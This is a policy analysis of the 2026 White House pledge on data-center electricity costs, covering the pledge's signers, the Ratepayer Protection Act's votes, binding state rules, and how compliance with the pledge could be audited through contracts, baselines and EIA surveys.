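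The White House also took credit for several deals with promised savings, all of which came before the pledge. DTE, for example, forecast $1.7 billion in benefits over 20 years from its contract with Google. The utility also promised not to file for another rate increase until at least 2028, provided that both Google and Oracle open their data centers. Across the country, utilities had asked regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases by late July. Many of those requests involve storm repairs, fuel and other costs unrelated to data centers, so household bills could rise even if every company kept its promises, and the total isn't evidence that any company broke them.

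Reputation gives communities some leverage, especially while a company still needs local permission to build. A company known for breaking promises might find it harder to win the next zoning vote. Brookings reports that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects in 2025, which represented $156 billion in potential investment.

People often oppose data centers for reasons other than energy costs. In a Gallup poll that Brookings cites, only 15% of opponents mentioned higher utility bills or energy costs, while 50% mentioned effects on resources. Whether companies keep the pledge may therefore have little effect on how many people oppose data centers. Local officials also lose much of their leverage once a data center has opened.

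### The expansion of July 23

On July 23, 2026, the White House expanded the pledge to utilities, rural cooperatives, data center developers and 23 governors. Latitude Media reported nearly 200 signers that day. The White House now counts more than 300 organizations. It labels roughly 200 of the names on its list as cooperatives, about 70 as utilities and nearly 50 as data center companies.

According to the White House, the signers cover about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, and the pledge protects 263 million people. The 263 million figure seems to include everyone who lives where a signer operates. The pledge does not give those people a right to lower bills or an office where they can file complaints.

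It is also unclear what a utility promises when it joins. All five commitments are written for companies with data centers. A utility without any can't, for example, pay for the wires that "their data centers" require. It could propose tariffs that carry out the companies' commitments, but several of the new signers had already done that.

Some signers are trade associations, which don't set their members' rates. One of them, the American Public Power Association, called the pledge a "nonbinding agreement".

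The governors' addendum to the White House text promises only what is possible "in our respective positions", and governors' powers differ by state. Governors can propose laws, veto them and press for changes to tax breaks. Ohio's governor also appoints the state's utility commissioners, while voters elect them in Georgia and Louisiana. A governor who did nothing could claim that nothing more was possible, and no one has the authority to rule otherwise.

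All 23 governors are Republicans. Only four of them, from Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia, lead states with territory in PJM, the region with the strongest evidence that data centers have raised household costs. Virginia's governor didn't sign, although Northern Virginia is the country's largest data center market. Shapiro didn't sign either, despite having his own standards, and neither did Florida's Ron DeSantis, who signed a state law on data centers in May.

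### Whether every party has signed

The White House notes that *The Wall Street Journal* and other skeptics questioned whether anyone could enforce the pledge, since state regulators and electricity buyers and sellers set power prices. It replies that, with the expansion, the pledge now has commitments "from every one of them".

No state utility commission is on the White House list or signed the addendum. The White House instead counts governors, whom it describes as the officials "who set rules", but commissions decide most rate cases.

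The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners isn't on the list either. The day after the original signing, its president, Ann Rendahl, said the association "appreciates the President's efforts" to keep customers from bearing data centers' costs, but she didn't commit it to anything (NARUC, 2026).

The commissions' absence doesn't mean they oppose the goal. A commission decides a rate case much as a court would, on evidence from each side. If it promised beforehand to charge data centers for everything, a company could argue that the commission had prejudged the case.

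The White House's argument is stronger for cooperatives and public utilities, because most set their own rates. When the Omaha Public Power District joins, the board that approves its rates can carry out the promise itself. The president also appoints the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, another signer, which gives the White House more influence there than over any privately owned utility. The pledge wouldn't stop these boards from changing their rates later. If a privately owned utility such as Duke or Dominion joins, it still needs a regulator's approval.

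The claim about sellers is only partly true. Constellation and Talen aren't on the list, although they receive the higher capacity prices and their reactors supply or will supply signatories under several of the contracts described earlier. PJM, which runs the capacity auctions, and the other regional grid operators aren't on it either, so none of these companies or operators has promised anything under the pledge.

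### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress came closest to acting with H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, sponsored. At the July committee session, Castor said that electric bills had risen by more than 18% on average in a year and a half (Office of Representative Kathy Castor, 2026).

The bill would add a standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. Under that law, Congress can write a standard for electric rates or service and require state commissions to consider it. A commission has to hold a hearing and reach a decision, but it can reject the standard. The Supreme Court upheld this method in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). In later cases, the court ruled that Congress can't order states to adopt federal policies as their own laws, which may help explain why the sponsors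 would only require commissions to consider the standard. Congress could avoid that problem by regulating utilities or data centers directly.

The standard in the U.S. House committee text has two parts:

- A utility's rates must recover from a large data center "the full, incremental cost" of any new generation, transmission or distribution needed to serve it, even if the data center ends its contract or stops buying power.
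- Before making such an upgrade, the utility must obtain financial assurances or contributions from the data center to cover the cost.

This standard is clearer and stricter than the pledge. In the earlier example, $1 billion of the $2 billion power plant's cost was still unrecovered when the data center's contract ended, which the pledge arguably allows. The standard would require the utility to design its rates to recover that $1 billion from the data center too. It wouldn't cover higher auction prices, because paying more for power from an existing plant isn't an upgrade.

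The standard would apply only in states that adopted it. State commissions would have one year to begin considering it and two years to decide. Cooperatives and city-owned utilities that set their own rates would face the same deadlines.

A state could skip the process for a utility if it had already put a comparable standard in place, if its commission had held a proceeding on one, or if its legislature had voted on one. The exemption doesn't depend on the result, so a state whose legislature had rejected such a standard would qualify.

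The original bill covered any nonresidential customer with a peak demand of at least 100 MW. Committee leaders limited it to data centers just before the July vote, according to *House committee narrows data center energy bill* (Davidson, 2026). Technology companies have argued that they deserve the same treatment as other large users, although Google and Microsoft had backed the bill. The committee approved the bill 52–0, but its announcement, *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026), still gave the original, wider definition.

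The full House passed the narrower version. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado objected that a steel mill or chip factory using 100 MW would place the same demand on the grid but be exempt from the rule. The objection is sound in principle, since a new line costs the same whoever needs it, but the exemption may have little effect for now in places like PJM, where data centers account for nearly all the forecast growth in demand.

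#### The votes in September

The House passed the bill on September 16 by 417 to 3. The next day, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican who had introduced a similar bill, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected. According to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026), Heinrich wanted a law "with real teeth" and offered his own bill, which would require large users to finance the grid infrastructure they need. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, blocked Heinrich's bill.

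On September 30, the Senate voted 57–43 in favor of taking up the House bill, but the motion needed 60 votes and failed. The four Democrats who voted in favor were Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock.

The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a mandatory rule, not one left to "suggestion or hope or whim". The Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of denying his party a win in an election year, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Husted, who was in a close race for his seat, called the bill the only available path to lower electricity prices.

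Schumer was right about what the bill would do, since a state could consider the standard and then reject it. But nearly all House Democrats had voted for the bill. Frank Pallone, their senior member on the energy committee, had called the bills before the committee "a good start" that didn't go far enough. Blocking this bill didn't produce a stronger law. Husted overstated the bill's effect, because the standard would mainly keep other customers from paying data centers' costs rather than lower prices.

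In *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*, Jones (2026) described the dispute as being about whether Congress or state regulators should decide how to divide costs. But under this bill, the states would have kept that decision.

The practical loss may be small. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already underway as states adopt large-load tariffs (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Bob Latta, a Republican who supported the bill, noted that Ohio and many other states already have such tariffs. The bill would have mattered most in states that hadn't yet looked at the issue, where a compulsory proceeding would have let consumer advocates present evidence.

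As of October 23, the legislative tracker PRIA showed no vote after September 30. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

### State rules that already bind

Some states have gone further than either the pledge or the House bill. A 2025 Oregon law requires a separate class for data centers above 20 MW and contracts of at least ten years. In May 2026 the state's commission applied the law to Portland General Electric, where data centers can't negotiate an exemption from the class and are subject to the 90% minimum payment and longer terms described earlier.

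Portland General Electric has since joined the pledge. It had asked the commission for an 80% minimum, so its customers' stronger protection comes from the law and the commission's order, not from the pledge.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed a law on data centers and other large electricity users in June 2025, more than a year before he signed the addendum. Brookings reports that the law requires these users to pay the up-front costs of connecting to the grid, but that legislators rejected proposals to require separate rates for them. Part of the promise about wires is therefore compulsory in Texas, but the promise about separate rates is still voluntary.

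A commission order can be as binding as a statute. In November 2025, Virginia's State Corporation Commission created a rate class for customers that need at least 25 MW. These customers must sign contracts of at least 14 years, pay minimum charges and provide millions of dollars in collateral per megawatt.

| | Date | Who has a legal duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Signed March 2026 | Nobody | Nothing that a court or agency clearly could enforce |
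| H.R. 9340 | Passed the House in September 2026; not law | State commissions, and utilities that set their own rates | Consider a standard and decide within two years |
| Texas law | June 2025 | Data centers and other large users | Pay connection costs up front |
| Oregon law and order | 2025 and May 2026 | Portland General Electric and its large data centers | Use separate rates, long contracts and a 90% minimum for generation and transmission |
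| Virginia order | November 2025 | Customers of 25 MW or more | Pay at least 85% of contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of generation costs, under 14-year contracts |

A binding rule can still require less than the pledge seems to promise. In Virginia, for example, a data center that used no power could leave 40% of its contracted generation costs unpaid. Travis Kavulla, a former chairman of Montana's utility commission, thinks Virginia may have to adjust its rates further to reflect all the costs data centers impose on the system.

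Minnesota requires data centers to contribute up to $5 million a year to energy efficiency programs, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project. The pledge doesn't mention such contributions, which could give other customers some benefit even if nobody can calculate exactly how much a data center has added to their bills.

Many other states are considering their own laws. By February 20, 2026, legislators in 30 states had filed more than 300 bills about data centers, including 18 that would require a separate rate class for large users. In March, the Oklahoma House of Representatives voted 92–2 for a bill covering new loads of at least 75 MW and sent it to the state senate, according to its announcement, *House Advances Rep. Boles' Bill to Protect Ratepayers* (2026).

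Some other states have stopped short of binding rules. California's 2025 law requires its commission to assess whether data centers shift costs to other customers, but doesn't forbid the practice. Georgia's legislature considered but didn't pass a bill this year that would have barred utilities from charging regular customers for large data centers' electricity costs. Governor Brian Kemp signed the addendum a few months later. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any new bill.

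## How compliance could be checked

The White House text requires no reports, names no auditor and sets no baseline against which to measure change, and Trump's proclamation adds none of these. An outsider checking whether a company kept the pledge would have to piece together evidence from records that utilities, grid operators and agencies keep for other purposes.

| Commitment | What would count as a breach | Record that would show it | Who holds the record | Is it public? |
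|---|---|---|---|---|
| New power supply | A company's demand grows by more than the new supply it has arranged | Data center meter readings, power contracts and plant output | The company, its utility and the plant's owner | Plant output usually is; meter readings and contracts usually aren't |
| Wires and substations | Other customers pay for an upgrade that a data center required | The upgrade's cost, its cause and the way regulators divided the cost | The utility, the grid operator and the state commission | Partly; many project lists don't identify the data center |
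| Separate rates and unused power | A company refuses a separate rate, or pays only for the power it uses | The contract and the monthly bills | The company and its utility; the commission often has the contract | Standard tariffs are; individual contracts often aren't, and bills aren't |
| Local jobs and training | A company builds without hiring locally or setting up any training | Payrolls with home addresses, and course enrollment | The company, its contractors and the training provider | Rarely |
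| Backup generators | A company could have run its generators in a shortage and refused | The grid operator's request and the generators' running hours | The grid operator, the company and sometimes the state air agency | Grid alerts are; a single site's response usually isn't |

The promises about wires and rates would be the easiest to check if the records were open, because utilities already tell regulators what they build and what they charge. The jobs promise is so loose that a few local hires and one short course might satisfy it. The promise about backup generators can't be checked until a grid operator asks for help. PJM came close to asking on July 2 but never gave the instruction, so nobody learned which data centers would have complied.

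Checking the promise of new supply would take three numbers for each company:

shortfall = demand now − demand at signing − new supply in service

If a signatory used 5,000 MW in March 2026 and uses 8,000 MW in 2029, its demand will have grown by 3,000 MW. With 2,200 MW of new supply running by then, it would be 800 MW short, assuming "new energy demands" means all growth after the signing. An auditor would have to repeat the calculation for each separate grid, because spare supply in Texas does little to meet demand in Virginia.

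The companies could check their own compliance, but most don't publish enough for anyone else to do so. Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that most of the largest operators report a single electricity total for the whole company. Amazon's total could include its warehouses and grocery stores as well as its data centers. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major AI data center operators, in which only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately. Utilities know more, because a developer has to state its peak demand when it asks for a connection. But that figure is the most a site might draw, and actual use can be much lower.

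### The bill nobody receives

The proclamation's guarantee is harder to check than any of the five commitments. As printed in the Federal Register (2026), it promises that data centers' energy needs "will not increase household electricity costs". Testing that means comparing a real bill with one that doesn't exist:

effect of the data center = actual bill − estimated bill without the data center

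Suppose a household paid $1,800 for electricity in the year before a data center opened and pays $1,920 a year three years later. The bills show a $120 increase, but the data center's share of it depends on an estimate of what the household would have paid without the data center.

| What would have happened without the data center | Estimated bill | Effect of the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else would have changed | $1,800 | Raised the bill by $120 |
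| Storm repairs and old lines would have added some cost | $1,860 | Raised the bill by $60 |
| The same costs would have fallen on fewer sales | $1,980 | Lowered the bill by $60 |

A critic could choose the first row and the utility the last, and both could be using the same correct bills.

PJM's market monitor solved a simpler version of this problem when it recalculated the capacity auctions without data centers. It had the power plants' actual offers and a fixed set of rules for turning offers into a price. Household bills are harder to recalculate because they reflect years of decisions by a utility and its regulators, and no formula can determine which plants they would have approved without data centers.

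The best available baseline is probably a forecast the utility made before it had a data center deal to defend, such as its last long-term plan. That forecast will go out of date as fuel prices change and storms do damage, so regulators could decide in advance which parts to update. They might put in actual fuel prices each year but keep the plan's original list of plants and power lines, so that the utility couldn't later claim it would have built an expensive plant anyway.

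Whether a deal benefits other customers also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a data center pays $80 million a year more than it costs to serve. Compared with having no data center, other customers gain $80 million. But if the utility's standard rate would have brought in $120 million above cost, the company's special deal leaves them $40 million worse off than the standard rate. The utility can announce the $80 million saving without mentioning the $40 million loss.

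### The savings announced in July

When the White House expanded the pledge on July 23, 2026, it said the pledge was "already delivering real relief" and gave examples from seven states. It didn't cite a regulatory case, give the date of a deal or explain what it had compared bills with for any of these examples.

In Indiana, the White House expects the utility NiSource to "return" at least $1.4 billion to its customers over 15 years because of arrangements with Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. That averages about $93 million a year. If the money is spread evenly, it is worth about $850 million today at a 7% discount rate, the rate used for the utility's return in earlier examples.

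The word "return" suggests credits on customers' bills. If it means that, an auditor could add up the credits without a baseline and check whether customers had received $1.4 billion. But that total wouldn't show whether customers had saved money overall. If the same data centers added $120 million a year to other parts of the bill, customers who received $93 million a year in credits would still pay $27 million a year more.

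Checking the Georgia savings claim requires a baseline from the start. According to the White House, Southern Company is keeping its base rates frozen until 2030, which will save customers more than $1.7 billion, or over $100 a year for a typical household. But a freeze saves money only if rates would otherwise have risen. If a utility would have asked for $600 million more a year, a three-year freeze appears to save $1.8 billion, but the saving is only $900 million if regulators would have granted half the request. The utility can make the freeze look more generous by describing a larger increase that it never had to justify.

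Base rates also usually leave out fuel, so bills can rise during a freeze. The White House doesn't say how long the $100 saving lasts. If all $1.7 billion went to households at $100 a year each, it would cover 2 million households for eight and a half years, or 4 million for just over four.

The dates matter because the pledge can't have caused a deal that predates it. The White House credited the pledge with DTE's agreements with Google and Oracle in Michigan, but regulators had approved the contracts for Oracle's campus in December 2025. Louisiana is less clear. Only the first of Entergy's two agreements with Meta clearly predates the pledge, and the White House doesn't specify which one makes Meta pay all the costs of connecting its campus. For Indiana and Georgia, the relevant dates are those of the signed contracts and the rate orders, since a press release can come long before or after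 either.

A deal made before the pledge may still be good for customers, but it is better evidence of what regulators and companies were already willing to do than of what the pledge added.

The Texas example would be the simplest to test. The White House says the developer Crusoe is powering a new 900 MW campus in Abilene "entirely" from its own gas plants and batteries. That claim would be false if the campus drew any power from the grid, regardless of the effect on anyone's bill.

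On December 3, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026). The bill the Senate passed in November directed federal regulators to require large data centers to pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades needed to serve them, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, had blocked the weaker House bill in September.

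Citing a report by the consultancy Grid Strategies, Heinrich's office said data centers could have to contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. The estimate may be wrong, but anyone who doubts it knows the period it covers, the baseline (about $20 billion) and whose assumptions to examine.

### Contracts that the public can't read

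Even with a perfect baseline, no one can check compliance without knowing what the data center pays. Contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential, and landowners and public officials regularly have to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026), from Senator Warren's office. Martin and Peskoe found the same secrecy in the 40 special-contract cases they reviewed.

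Suppose a utility publishes a contract for a 500 MW data center. The public can see the size and the 15-year term, but the utility has blacked out the monthly charge and the minimum payment. The equipment for the site costs the utility $40 million a year. Here are two sets of terms that could be under the black ink, for a year in which the data center uses no power:

500,000 kW × 80% × $10 a month × 12 = $48 million

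500,000 kW × 60% × $7 a month × 12 = $25.2 million

Under the first set of terms, the data center covers the cost and contributes another $8 million, while under the second, other customers owe $14.8 million. In both cases, the public would see the same document and the company could say that it pays for power it doesn't use.

To check DTE's assurance that "aggregate revenues" would cover the costs of the Saline Township campus, someone would need the payments and costs for each year, because a total for the whole contract could hide years in which costs exceeded payments.

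Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Rivals can estimate roughly how much computing a company plans to add from the amount of power it reserves. A utility that reveals a discount may have to offer it to the next customer too. These reasons justify limiting who reads the contract, but they don't rule out an audit. Consumer advocates can often read confidential terms during a rate case if they promise not to disclose them. An independent auditor could do the same and publish only the result, for example that payments covered 94% of the cost of serving the site last year.

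The public would then have to trust the auditor, so it would matter who chose and paid for the audit. Published tariffs avoid much of this problem. Anyone can read AEP Ohio's minimum charges and exit fee, for example, and work out what a site of a given size must pay.

### What the federal government plans to collect

On March 25, 2026, three weeks after the signing, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, to require data centers and other large users to report every year. In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they called mandatory reporting critical "to ensure adherence to" the pledge's commitments.

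They argued that EIA didn't need a new law. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 already lets it demand information from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". Congress passed that law after the 1973 oil embargo. The government had relied on voluntary reports from energy companies and, as Maksimov recounts, lacked credible statistics during the crisis.

EIA announced its first surveys of data centers on the day of the letter. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, or the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, and planned to ask each about at least one site, according to an EIA press release (2026). It used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in the Northern Virginia and DC area.

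These pilot studies were voluntary and were meant to test which questions companies could answer well. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Warren in an April 9 letter that the agency would run a second round in at least three more states and finish both rounds by September 30 (EIA, 2026). To reduce the burden on respondents, EIA would ask each one only some of the questions. Abbey also said the results would not be official statistics.

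The topics that EIA listed in the press release and the letter overlap only slightly with what the senators wanted.

| What the senators asked for | What EIA listed for the pilots |
|---|---|
| Hourly, annual and peak electricity use | Annual use |
| Prices and rates paid | Not listed |
| Upfront payments and security deposits | Not listed |
| Ability to cut or shift power use | Not listed |
| Power used by AI servers compared with ordinary cloud computing | Server metrics, with no such comparison listed |
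| Cost of grid upgrades and who pays for them | Not listed |

EIA also planned to ask about on-site generation, which the senators had raised separately. An analyst could use that information and annual electricity use to begin to check the promise of new supply. But EIA did not list rates or upgrade costs, the subjects of the second and third commitments, so the survey might not show whether a data center had paid for its own substation.

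Abbey wrote that EIA "currently" planned to develop a mandatory survey after the pilots. The senators overstated their victory under the headline *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026).

EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27. It would cover every data center whose computing equipment is designed to use at least 1 MW, far below the 20 to 100 MW at which most of the special tariffs begin. EIA expects 1,400 respondents a year, each spending an average of about 8.7 hours on the survey, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Together, respondents would spend about $1.16 million a year to comply, much less than the cost of a single substation.

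EIA didn't list the questions in the notice or state whether companies would have to respond. It is taking comments until January 26, 2027, so commenters can still ask it to include questions about rates and upgrade costs. The form then needs approval from the White House budget office.

Even a mandatory survey with all the senators' questions would be a limited check on the pledge. The senators had recommended making the information public, but EIA plans to publish only combined figures, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law also generally prevents an agency from using a company's answers to regulate or penalize it. Combined figures could still show that some companies had fallen short, though not which ones. This would be the case if, for example, data centers in one state added 3,000 MW of demand while only 500 MW of new supply opened on the same grid.

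The survey would also come too late to establish what each company was using before March 4. EIA would run it in 2027 and ask about the previous year, so its first national figures would cover 2026, the year of the signing. The companies could fill the gap by publishing their own figures for 2025.

BAAJA may produce more useful data on rates. The law mostly covers environmental reviews and permits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), which summarizes the bill as introduced. But the law also requires utilities to report separately the electricity they sell to data centers, Edwards wrote, citing a fact sheet. EIA will have to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of utilities, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

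Utilities already use that form to report sales and prices. If they have to report revenue from data centers as well as sales, anyone could calculate an average price. For a utility that sold 4 million MWh to data centers for $280 million:

$280 million ÷ 4 million MWh = $70 per MWh, or 7 cents per kWh

If a utility serves only one data center, the average price would be that customer's own, which its contract may keep secret. The price also wouldn't show what the data center costs to serve. If serving it costs 8 cents per kWh, other customers are covering a shortfall of $40 million a year.

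FERC has also approved a proposal requiring utilities, including those in PJM, to report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry of large loads, 商傳媒 reported. The registry would at least give an auditor a list of sites to start from.

The Department of Energy wants more continuous monitoring. In an October filing at FERC, it argued that tracking whether each project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" can help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). Such tracking would help account for data centers that never open, which an annual survey would miss even though forecasts of their demand may already have raised prices.

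### How researchers scored an earlier promise

Researchers have already tried to use public evidence to check voluntary promises to the White House. In 2023, AI companies made commitments on the safety and security of their systems, and, as with the 2026 pledge, nobody set up a way to monitor them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria for judging whether it had kept its promises.

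OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. Five of those six (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) later signed the electricity pledge.

This method can score a company that keeps a promise without disclosing it as low as one that ignores the promise, and that problem would be worse for electricity. The researchers acknowledged that, more than two years later, what companies had done to fulfill the commitments remained "highly uncertain based on public information". They also found that the wording was often too vague to establish which steps a commitment required. Anyone scoring the pledge would likewise have to decide what "additive" and "where possible" mean, and a company with a low score could blame the rubric.

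Separating disclosure from performance would make such a score fairer. Suppose a signatory has ten data centers and publishes its grid upgrade payments for four, having paid in full at each of them. A simple score would be 40%. It would be more accurate to report that the company disclosed its payments for 40% of its sites and kept its promise at all of those. Readers could then decide how suspicious to be about the other six.

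The researchers called the lack of monitoring a "key design flaw" and made three recommendations for future commitments. They noted that the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse had adopted some of them. The 2026 pledge still included no monitoring.
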